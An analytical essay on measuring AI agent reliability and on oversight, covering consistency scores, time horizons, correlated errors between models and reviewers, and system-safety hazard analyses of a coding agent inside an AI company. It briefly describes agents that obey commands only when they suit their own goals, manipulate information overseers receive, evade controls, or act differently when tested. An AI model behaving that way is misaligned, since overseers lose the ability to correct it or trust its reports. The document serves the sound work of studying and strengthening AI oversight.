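An agent that usually succeeds can still score as low as 0.36. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each run, it has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.8⁵), although it is almost certain to succeed at least once. A demonstration can hide the failures because the demonstrator can rerun the agent until it works, whereas a customer asking for a refund gets only one run.

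Using only five runs per task also tends to inflate the agents' consistency scores. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at a task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so the average score is 0.2. In general, the formula overstates the true value by an average of 4*p*(1 − *p*)/5, where *p* is now the true chance of success. Comparisons between models remain broadly fair because all of them had five runs, but the published consistency scores are probably somewhat too high.

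### What improved and what did not

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think the airline tasks may be easier to do consistently because they are more structured, though they do not rule out other explanations.

Calibration did improve noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is correct about 80% of the time. Many of the earlier models reported confidence far above their accuracy. The newest models also broke the rules of the airline tasks much less often. Their most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, for example by refunding too much.

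Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The study also measured discrimination, which is high when an agent reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse.

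If an agent reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them, it has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a reviewer decide which tasks to check. The newest agents have moved roughly in this direction on GAIA. Their average confidence has become more accurate, but their confidence on any one task is no better a warning of failure than before.

Most models did very well when their tools failed or data arrived in a new format, but several did worse when only the wording of the user's request changed. The tool-failure result needs some care because the test may have exposed agents to few uncorrected faults. It injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but the published pseudocode then makes up to three recovery attempts, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three would fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an uncorrected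 fault would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances cover only part of what agents meet in real use.

The researchers list other limitations too. Two benchmarks cover only a narrow slice of the work agents do, and the researchers used one software framework for each, when another might have given different results. The rule violations were judged by GPT-4o, a language model that makes errors of its own. The researchers also turned off the randomness in how a model chooses its words wherever they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not have that setting, so the consistency of older and newer models was not measured under quite the same conditions. Reasoning models still came out as generally more reliable than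 the others.

The safety score can hide grave violations, which matters to anyone who sets a pass mark. It is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, on a scale where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a grave one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, and so does one that commits a grave violation in 2.5% of tasks. An airline would much prefer the first agent. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that averaging does not hide rare disasters, but multiplying probability by severity can hide them too. Probability and severity are more informative as separate figures.

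One objection is that these measurements will become unnecessary as models get better, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that new benchmarks keep getting harder. Their reply is convincing for now, but it is weaker for narrow, routine jobs, where an agent could approach perfect accuracy much sooner.

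They also recommend demanding more reliability from an agent that works alone than from one whose output a person approves. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks, they write, may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. This seems right, but it assumes that the reviewer reliably catches the agent's errors, which the driving experiments in the previous section give reason to doubt. The reviewer's own error rate needs measuring before anyone relaxes the requirement for the agent.

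### Error rates that depend on the length of the task

A single error rate is of little use for an agent that may spend ten seconds on one task and a day on another. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports a "time horizon" instead. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and record how often a model completes each one. They then fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time a person needs. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. Both are measured in human working time, not the time the model takes.

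Most headlines use the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimate in December 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under two hours to over twenty hours. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes. To cut the failure rate from one in two to one in five, a user would have had to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or about 93 minutes for this model. The measured value was much shorter. Task length therefore does not explain all the failures, and some fairly short tasks must have been hard for the model for other reasons. A manager who assigns only short tasks will avoid many failures but cannot count on avoiding all of them.

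Even one failure in five is a very high rate by the standards of safety engineering, where SPAR-H's starting rate for diagnosis is one error in a hundred. The rates describe different work, since reactor crews train for their emergencies and METR's tasks are often new to the model. Extending the curve through these two points would give 90% success at tasks of about seven minutes and 99% at about seven seconds. The seven-second estimate isn't reliable, because a curve fitted mainly to frequent failures is a poor guide to rare ones. But the extrapolation does show that a horizon of several hours is far from evidence that a model can be left alone for that long.

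Newer models have gone well beyond Opus 4.5, but METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Higher estimates can show that a model is very capable, but they are a poor basis for predicting how often it will fail on a job that takes a person several days.

### How many trials a claim of rare failure needs

Suppose a company wants to claim that its agent makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the trials were independent, the chance of *n* trials without a single failure would be 0.9999ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

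*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

About 30,000 trials without a failure, or 3 divided by the claimed failure rate, would support the claim at 95% confidence. One failure does not refute the claim, but the company would then need about 47,400 trials in all to support it.

In Rabanser and colleagues' study, each agent had 130 normal runs on the airline tasks, five for each of 26 tasks. If an agent never failed, this would show only that its failure rate was below about 2.3%. Even that limit is optimistic, because five runs of one task are not five independent trials. If each task counted once, the limit would be about 11%. The study was designed to compare models and does this reasonably well, but its sample is too small to support a claim about rare disasters.

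Established safety standards require rates this low. Rabanser and colleagues write that SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level in the international standard IEC 61508, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, but that figure is ten times too strict. For a safety function that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the SIL 4 band runs from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000, and the probability must stay below the upper figure. For a function that works continuously, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and the SIL 4 limit is one in 100 million hours. The error does not affect the paper's measurements, but a regulator who copied it would require 300,000 failure-free trials instead of 30,000.

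A company could feasibly run 30,000 trials of an AI agent. At ten minutes each, the trials would take 5,000 hours of running time, and it can run hundreds of copies at once. No plant could put reactor crews through nearly that many simulated accidents. In this one respect, it should be easier to learn how often an AI agent fails than how often a person does.

The harder condition is that trials must resemble real use. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability of working without failure for a set time under set conditions. Estimating it requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and limits on the operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents currently have none of the three. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or meet web pages and requests that the test writers did not anticipate. A model may also behave differently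 when it recognises that it is being tested.

A company can get a more reliable error rate by narrowing the agent's job. An agent that handles only refunds under one airline's rules faces a fairly stable mix of requests, and the airline could test it on a random sample of last month's real cases. The measured error rate would hold for that agent, those rules and that mix of customers. If the supplier replaced the underlying model, the airline would have to measure the rate again from scratch.

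Testing alone can't show that the rarest failures are rare enough, even when the conditions are well known. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers reach such low rates by testing individual parts, adding backups and multiplying the failure rates. An AI company could do the same with an agent and a checker, but the multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently, as with the slices in the Swiss cheese model described in the first section.

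## Whether a second reviewer, human or AI, catches the first one's errors

A company that multiplies the failure rates of an AI agent and its checker is treating their errors as independent, as many organisations have long done with people. Two nurses check a dose, a bank asks for two signatures on a large payment, and under separation of duties the person who orders goods cannot also approve the invoice. These rules are partly meant to stop fraud, but they protect against honest errors as well as people expect only if the second person errs independently of the first.

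### Two-person checks in practice

Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, describe how nuclear plants and hospitals have a second person check work. In independent verification, the checker inspects the valve or calculation later and apart from the person who did the work. In peer-checking, two people together agree on each action before one of them carries it out. They found no evidence on how well these checks perform in the nuclear and energy industries, and they cite a review of drug double-checks that found too little evidence to support or reject the practice.

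They also helped to review checking at a British nuclear operator, where two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Staff assumed that the other person would spot any error, and some did not like to question a senior colleague. Badly designed checks also let the first person influence what the second expects to find. A nurse who says "that's five millilitres" before handing over the syringe makes her colleague more likely to see five millilitres.

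### THERP's five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann addressed this problem in the manual for THERP, the table-based method in the previous section. The manual, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), defines five levels of dependence between two tasks, which may be done by one person or two. Let *k* be the chance that the second person errs when the tasks are independent. The formulas give the chance that the second person errs if the first has erred, and the last two columns show the results for two people who each err 1% of the time.

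| Dependence | Chance of a second error after a first | With *k* = 0.01 | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Two reviewers are about fifty times as likely to both err under high dependence as under independence. Adding a third reviewer doesn't solve the problem. If the third depends on the second as strongly as the second depends on the first, all three err about once in 390 attempts, compared with once in a million if they were independent.

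Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine THERP's five dependence formulas into one. If the first person errs, the probability that the second does too is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *k* is the second person's error rate and *a* is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. When both people have the same error rate, *a* is also the correlation between their errors, so high dependence (50%) means a correlation of 0.5.

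Dependence can come from a shared tool as well as a shared belief. In an example from the NRC's 1980 draft of the handbook, a technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If he got each one wrong separately, one time in a hundred, all three would be wrong once in a million. But suppose he sets up the test equipment wrongly one time in a hundred. In half of these cases the resulting error is small, and he has a 10% chance of never becoming suspicious. In the other half it is large, and the chance is one in a thousand. All three instruments then end up wrong with probability

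0.01 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0005,

or about once in 2,000 attempts. This is a common-cause failure.

The percentages behind the five levels are educated guesses, and the draft called them interim. It rejected a division into quarters because that made low dependence look far worse than none, and a logarithmic scale because that made joint errors look implausibly rare. Yang and Park report that analysts have used the equations unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park's own estimates, from student operators on a simplified simulator, range from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate is based on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and since every listed pair failed together at least once, the estimates are probably too high.

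Researchers understand why one check depends on another better than they understand how strong the dependence is. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, trace it mainly to mindset, a wrong picture of the situation that persists from one action to the next. They expect dependence when a checker stands beside the operator, knows and trusts the operator, and uses no form. For such checks, SPAR-H normally assumes at least moderate dependence for the second checker and at least high dependence for the next, so each additional checker receives less credit for catching errors.

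*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) distinguishes slips from mistakes. After a slip, another error is no more likely than usual, because the operator still understands the situation, but after a mistake, further errors are more likely until new information changes the operator's mind. The same reasoning plausibly applies to reviewers. A colleague has a good chance of noticing that a nurse picked up the wrong vial, but won't catch a dosing error if both of them learned the same wrong rule.

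### Twenty-seven programs with the same faults

Programmers working separately can make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

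Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the programs had failed independently.

Some pairs were much worse. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all of them too. Fewer than one such shared failure would be expected by chance. Someone using version 20 to check version 8 would never have had a fully correct output to compare with the faulty one.

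About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these shared faults came from the problem itself. Each program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. In a questionnaire, the programmers named surprisingly similar parts as the hardest.

These were short programs for one task, written mostly by people with less than a year's experience outside their degrees, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. The result annoyed some advocates of N-version programming, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. The original paper claimed that the technique may improve reliability less than the theory predicts,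 not that it is useless. No input caused more than eight programs to fail, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs.

In 1986, nobody would have paid for 27 versions of the same program. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to generate many programs from one specification. How much that helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

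### How often language models make the same mistake

Comparing two models' answers can expose an error when the answers differ, but not when both models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models agree when both are wrong on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected because almost everyone finds certain wrong options plausible, but whatever the reason for the agreement, the second model doesn't expose the error.

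Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. After accounting for other factors, they found that sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Buying the checker from another supplier therefore adds some diversity, but far less than a customer might expect.

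The pattern is stronger in a recent test of legal knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answer key could not tell which one. (Fifteen random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer about as often.)

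*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose unless those forecasters faced similar questions.

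Faulty tests can also inflate measures of shared error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, and found cases where the models agreed because the question or its official answer was flawed. Such flaws probably do not explain all shared errors, but researchers who measure them should check the unanimous ones by hand.

In most of this research, models answer questions, whereas a reviewer judges someone else's answer. Kim and colleagues came closer to testing review by using the best model from each company as a judge, with the judge's own answers as the answer key. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions. If the judge gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the other 30, and rejects 3 of the model's right answers, the judged score is 77. The judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, in some cases by a large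 margin when the model came from the same company. They underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is different.

An AI company that grades a small model with its own larger one should expect the score to be too high. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against questions with known answers. They did not test whether a judge that reads the other model's reasoning would catch more errors or be persuaded to accept them.

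### Would a human and an AI miss different things?

People and language models seem more likely to have different weaknesses. Radpour (2026) argues this about laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. LabSafety Bench, a test of models, had judged current ones unsafe because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that an imperfect model can still be a useful second check. People miss hazards because they are tired, absorbed in a task or used to a danger, and a model does not get tired.

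To show the benefit, Radpour multiplies miss rates. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and the model misses 30%, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. This is the independence assumption again, and Radpour supports it with an argument about causes, without measuring the correlation. If *h* and *m* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses, then

both miss = *hm* + *r*√(*h*(1 − *h*)*m*(1 − *m*)).

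A correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, though it falls between THERP's moderate and high dependence for equal error rates. Radpour's three cases then look like this:

| Who checks | Human alone misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested human (80%), weaker AI (60%) | 20% | 8% | 13.9% |
| Rested human (80%), average AI (70%) | 20% | 6% | 11.5% |
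| Tired human (50%), average AI (70%) | 50% | 15% | 21.9% |

The AI helps in every row, so Radpour is right that a model that scores below 70% can still be useful as a checker. But in the middle case, the model catches only about 42% of the hazards the researcher missed, although it catches 70% of hazards overall. As a result, both miss nearly twice as many hazards as they would if their errors were independent.

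The calculation also assumes that the researcher stays as careful as before and acts on every correct warning. Radpour acknowledges both problems, calling them complacency and adherence, but leaves them out of the table. With a correlation of 0.3, the whole benefit disappears if the researcher relaxes and starts to miss 44% of hazards on her own. False alarms also matter, though Radpour regards them as mere friction. Therac-25 operators saw so many error messages that they got used to pressing P to proceed.

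Radpour also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is a substantial improvement, but more than half of the errors remained, and the totals do not show whether the AI made the same errors as the doctors or the doctors ignored its advice.

Radpour's argument seems to hold better for slips than for mistakes. The fatigue that makes a researcher forget a valve at the end of a night shift doesn't affect a model. But the model learned chemistry from texts that people wrote, so both may miss a hazard that the textbooks neglect. The correlation between their errors could be close to zero for slips and high for mistakes.

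To settle the question with paired data, researchers would plant known hazards in realistic work, have people and the model look for them separately, and record who found each one. Overall accuracy scores, such as those LabSafety Bench reports, cannot show how often people and the model miss the same hazards. With 200 hazards and the miss rates above, both would miss about 12 if their errors were independent and about 23 if the correlation were 0.3, so the experiment need not be huge. It should report forgotten steps and gaps in knowledge separately. To test whether the AI's warnings make people less careful, a further group would have to work with the warnings in view.

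### What a rule on second review should require

The EU AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match should stop one person from copying the other. The rule is less likely to catch errors if both people see the same blurred photograph and the same high match score, because whatever misleads the first person is likely to mislead the second.

A better rule would specify what the second reviewer sees. That reviewer should form a judgement from the original material before learning the first reviewer's conclusion, and should preferably have information the first reviewer lacked. For an AI agent that handles refunds, an ordinary program that recalculates each amount from the fare rules may be a better checker than a second language model that reads the agent's explanation. The program has its own faults, but it is unlikely to misread a customer's email in the same way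 as the agent.

The rule should also require anyone who claims that two checks are independent to prove it, as THERP does for the small steps within a task. Until a company has measured how often its reviewer misses the agent's errors, a regulator could assume high dependence. If each check fails once in 100 times, the regulator would then assume that both fail together about once in 200.

A company can earn more credit for a reviewer by testing it on the agent's real errors. To show at 95% confidence that the reviewer misses fewer than 1% of them, the company needs a test in which the reviewer catches all of about 300 errors. An agent that errs in 1% of tasks takes about 30,000 tasks to make that many, so adding a reviewer does not avoid the large test calculated in the previous section. Planted errors are much quicker to collect, but they include only errors that someone has thought of,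 and the errors that both reviewers share may well be ones that nobody thought of. A more modest claim takes only about 3,000 tasks to support. If the reviewer catches all of the first 30 real errors, the company can claim that the reviewer catches at least 90% of errors and that the pair fails about once in a thousand tasks.

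## A hazard analysis of a coding agent inside an AI company

The safety of the whole arrangement depends on more than how often a company's agent and its reviewer both err. Someone also has to decide which of the agent's actions need review, change that rule when the agent changes, and stop the agent when something goes wrong. Harm can arise in the gaps between these jobs even if each person does their own properly. System safety engineers have methods for finding such gaps. In 2026 a small research team tried three of these methods on a coding agent (an AI agent that writes and changes software) working inside the company that built it.

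### Accidents as failures of control

Two of the three methods come from Leveson's model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, safety means keeping a system within constraints. For example, the pressure in a chemical reactor must never exceed a set value, and two aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, whether or not anything broke. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures.

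A controller in this model can be a person, a program, a team or a regulator. It gives commands to whatever it controls, gets feedback, and chooses its commands using a process model, its picture of the current state of things. Problems often start when that picture is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander this way. After the false touchdown signal from the legs, the computer's process model showed the craft on the ground, so the computer gave a command that would have been correct after a landing.

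*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the devices disabled them during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Each device worked as designed, so testing the devices for faults would not have predicted this.

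### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method of hazard analysis that applies this model before an accident happens. It has four steps.

1. The analyst lists the losses that the people involved will not accept, such as deaths or a leak of secrets, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the whole system that its designers can do something about. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, so their hazard is a release of radioactive material, not a cloud over the nearest city. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: the plant must not release radioactive material.
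2. She draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up.
3. She takes each command and works out when it would be unsafe. A controller can fail to give a necessary command, give one that does harm, give it too early or too late, or apply it for the wrong length of time.
4. She looks for loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. The controller may have had good information and decided badly, or the information may have been wrong or late. A safe command can also get lost on the way, or arrive and have no effect.

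Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. As evidence, they cite presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method. Leveson is more cautious in her 2026 article, where she writes that scientific comparisons with traditional tools are only beginning.

### Dobbe's lessons for AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. Reliable parts and reliable software are not enough to make a system safe. For example, engineers might remove bias from a crime-prediction model, but if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and the next model will learn from those arrests. A chain of events is a poor explanation of an accident because it leaves out the conditions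 that made those events possible. Probabilities can also mislead, because a single number may hide dangerous scenarios that nobody has spelled out.

Dobbe also adopts Leveson's view that operators' errors come from the environment they work in, and that blame hinders learning. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the test driver was looking at her phone. Most press coverage focused on the driver. The US accident investigators named her role as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Dobbe's last lesson is that the drift towards higher risk that Rasmussen described is predictable, so an organisation can watch for it through audits, investigations and reporting systems.

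His most telling example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that the process model should have included the effects of a wrong accusation on a family. Including them would have required designers to add a constraint against unjustified accusations and a proper way for families to contest them.

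He warns that these methods are hard to apply to something as flexible as AI, and that whoever models the system gains power over the people in it. His chapter argues mainly from past accidents, so it does not show what an analyst would find by examining a particular AI system.

### An order to stop that comes too late

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed the hazards of a coding agent at a generic frontier AI developer. They based the developer on the safety frameworks and other public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and on laws already in force. In their definition, loss of control occurs when people can no longer reliably restrain, check, reverse or halt the changes AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. To see what risks remain with safeguards in place, they assumed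 that the company already monitors its agents automatically, has people review code before it enters the shared software, restricts what at least some agents can do, and lets staff report concerns.

Their STPA model has three controllers: an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent itself. One chain through the analysis looks like this.

| Step | What the team identified |
|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control over the company's internal infrastructure or software |
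| Hazard | The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
| Constraint | Safeguards must always match or exceed them. If they fall short, the company must notice, then strengthen them or restrict the model |
| Unsafe control action | The oversight team orders the agent to stop too late, after it has produced something harmful |
| Cause | The company's decision procedure is too slow, or the warning reaches the team late |

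A hypothetical example shows why the cause matters. Suppose a harmful change spreads to other systems 20 minutes after the agent makes it. The warning takes 10 minutes to reach the oversight team, an engineer needs 5 minutes to understand it, and a manager takes another 15 to approve the stop. The order comes after 30 minutes, which is too late, even though everyone judged the situation correctly. A more accurate monitor would not help. If the engineer could stop the agent without approval, the order would come after 15 minutes, in time to prevent the spread. This would lead to some unnecessary stops, but they are usually easier to put right than a harmful change that has spread.

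Carlucci and colleagues say that another analyst could reach different results, and this chain illustrates how. Their list of hazards also includes the agent working faster than the overseers can detect a problem and step in. That hazard seems a more natural match for a late order to stop, but their table does not connect the two. An analyst who did connect them would put more weight on slowing the agent down or holding back its output until the overseers catch up.

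The team also used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios and a separate copy of the model to group them into 35 general types. The researchers checked the scenarios themselves and call the results candidates, not a complete list. This caution is justified because language models tend to make the same errors, so a model that helps analyse a coding agent may overlook weaknesses the two have in common.

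### Duties with no named owner

STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), introduced in Fleming's 2015 MIT thesis, is a method for checking a plan before anyone builds the system. The analyst looks for controllers without feedback, duties assigned to no one, and controllers that might work against each other. AI companies do not publish a single plan of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources and recorded every gap they found rather than guessing.

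The documents say a good deal about how companies monitor agents and restrict their access. They say much less about who sets the rules behind those controls. Four duties have no named owner:

- keeping the policy on the model's access to sensitive resources up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls
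- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, but the published documents do not identify who is responsible for them. The companies may well have assigned all four duties internally, but a regulator who reads only the published documents cannot tell whether a duty is unassigned or the company has not disclosed who holds it.

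Carlucci and colleagues also report that authority over deployment is uneven. The sources name an executive who can expand deployment by letting staff use a model temporarily before its full audit, but nobody with a matching power to contract it. However, in the team's own table, the same executive can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. The gap is therefore narrower: the sources name nobody who can pull back a model already in use when doubts arise. This is still serious, because doubts are likely to arise when staff have come to depend on the model, and someone must then be willing to take it away from them.

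This is probably the easiest of the team's findings to act on, because a company could publish the job title responsible for each duty without revealing anything useful to an attacker. But the finding does not show whether the person with that title would act in time.

### Safeguards that weaken together

A company can assign every duty and still become less safe through ordinary work. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Hollnagel described in a 2012 book, is a way to examine how this happens. The analyst divides the work into functions, such as writing or reviewing code, and records the inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, controls and time limits of each. She then traces how normal variation in one function affects the others. "Resonance" is the combination of several small variations into a large effect, although no function has failed.

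In Carlucci and colleagues' model, a single function sets the policies for the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. Over several months, staff grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same while the amount of code to review grows. Each decision is sensible by itself, but they all reduce the margin of safety, and they all respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster, tiredness with false alarms and growing trust in the agent.

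Three independent safeguards that each miss one harmful change in 100 together let one in a million through, as in the Swiss cheese example. If each slips to three misses in 100, 27 in a million get through. An auditor who examines one safeguard a year might consider each threefold decline tolerable, even though the combined failure rate has risen 27-fold. The actual rate could be higher still, because safeguards that decline for the same reasons may well miss the same changes.

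The gap can also open suddenly when the company upgrades the model but keeps monitoring that fits the old one. More gradually, the agent's own work can become the standard for judging it. The agent writes tests and documentation that reviewers and later agents rely on, so any systematic bias in its work ends up in the tests that ought to catch it.

FRAM calls for observation of how people actually work, and the researchers had only documents about how the work should go. Their account of drift is therefore a hypothesis about AI companies. To check it, they suggest that regulators collect figures over time, such as:

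- the number and age of exceptions to the agent's permissions
- the amount of agent-written code per reviewer
- the time between an alert and an intervention.

Current AI laws mostly require companies to publish frameworks rather than figures like these. Carlucci and colleagues would put summaries in public reports and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

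FRAM fits AI agents imperfectly. It assumes that the performance of technology varies little, but an agent's work varies about as much as a person's and comes much faster. The researchers had to override this assumption, and they suggest that FRAM needs a new category for functions that are neither human nor traditional machinery. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job under imperfect conditions, so the analysis would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded its controls.

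### Reviewers who read the agent's explanation first

When a coding agent proposes a change, it usually explains what the change does and why, and the reviewer reads this explanation before or alongside the code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the explanation anchors the review, so the reviewer checks whether the code fits the stated purpose instead of judging the code independently. They add that extra time would not solve the problem, because even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's account.

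Here the reviewer may check a great deal and still look in the wrong places, whereas in automation bias she checks too little. This can happen even when the agent isn't deceiving anyone. It may sincerely describe a security check as redundant and remove it, and a reviewer who has just read that description will probably find the removal reasonable.

The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not measure the effect. In a fairly simple experiment, half the reviewers would read the explanation first and half would read the code first, and researchers would count how many planted faults each group found. Withholding the explanation could backfire, because a long change is hard to understand without one. A company could instead ask reviewers to write down their main concerns about the code before they open the explanation.

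### When the agent resists control

An earlier study, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), covers some of what FRAM leaves out. It uses STAMP and STPA to produce a table of ways people can lose control of an AI system, which safety staff can use as prompts in the fourth step of STPA. The table includes cases where an AI system obeys commands only when they suit its own goals, and cases where it manipulates the information its overseers receive. A faster approval procedure would achieve little against such manipulation, because the overseers would not know they had anything to approve.

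The study also suggests that reluctance, as well as slow procedures, can delay intervention. An organisation may know that it should switch a system off but be unwilling to, because its revenue or a critical service depends on the system. Naming the official who can stop the system does not remove this reluctance.

On the other hand, Barrett and colleagues leave out most of the organisation that Carlucci and colleagues examine. Their model is a single loop with human controllers and a process that contains AI, and it covers only the system's operation. It excludes managers, regulators and interactions between several agents. Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and they found it straightforward to apply. However, they had written both the table and the example, and they did not compare the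 method with any other.

Both studies describe a gradual weakening of controls. Barrett and colleagues follow Leveson in arguing that organisations grow complacent when no accidents happen, and that weaknesses accumulate until some event exposes several of them at once. An investigation that addresses only that event leaves the other weaknesses in place. Because both studies draw on Leveson and Sean Fillingham is an author of both, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

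Barrett and colleagues do not claim to have found every route to loss of control, and they are unsure whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. They see some value in trying even there, because if nobody can draw a control structure that would work for a planned system, that is a reason not to build it.

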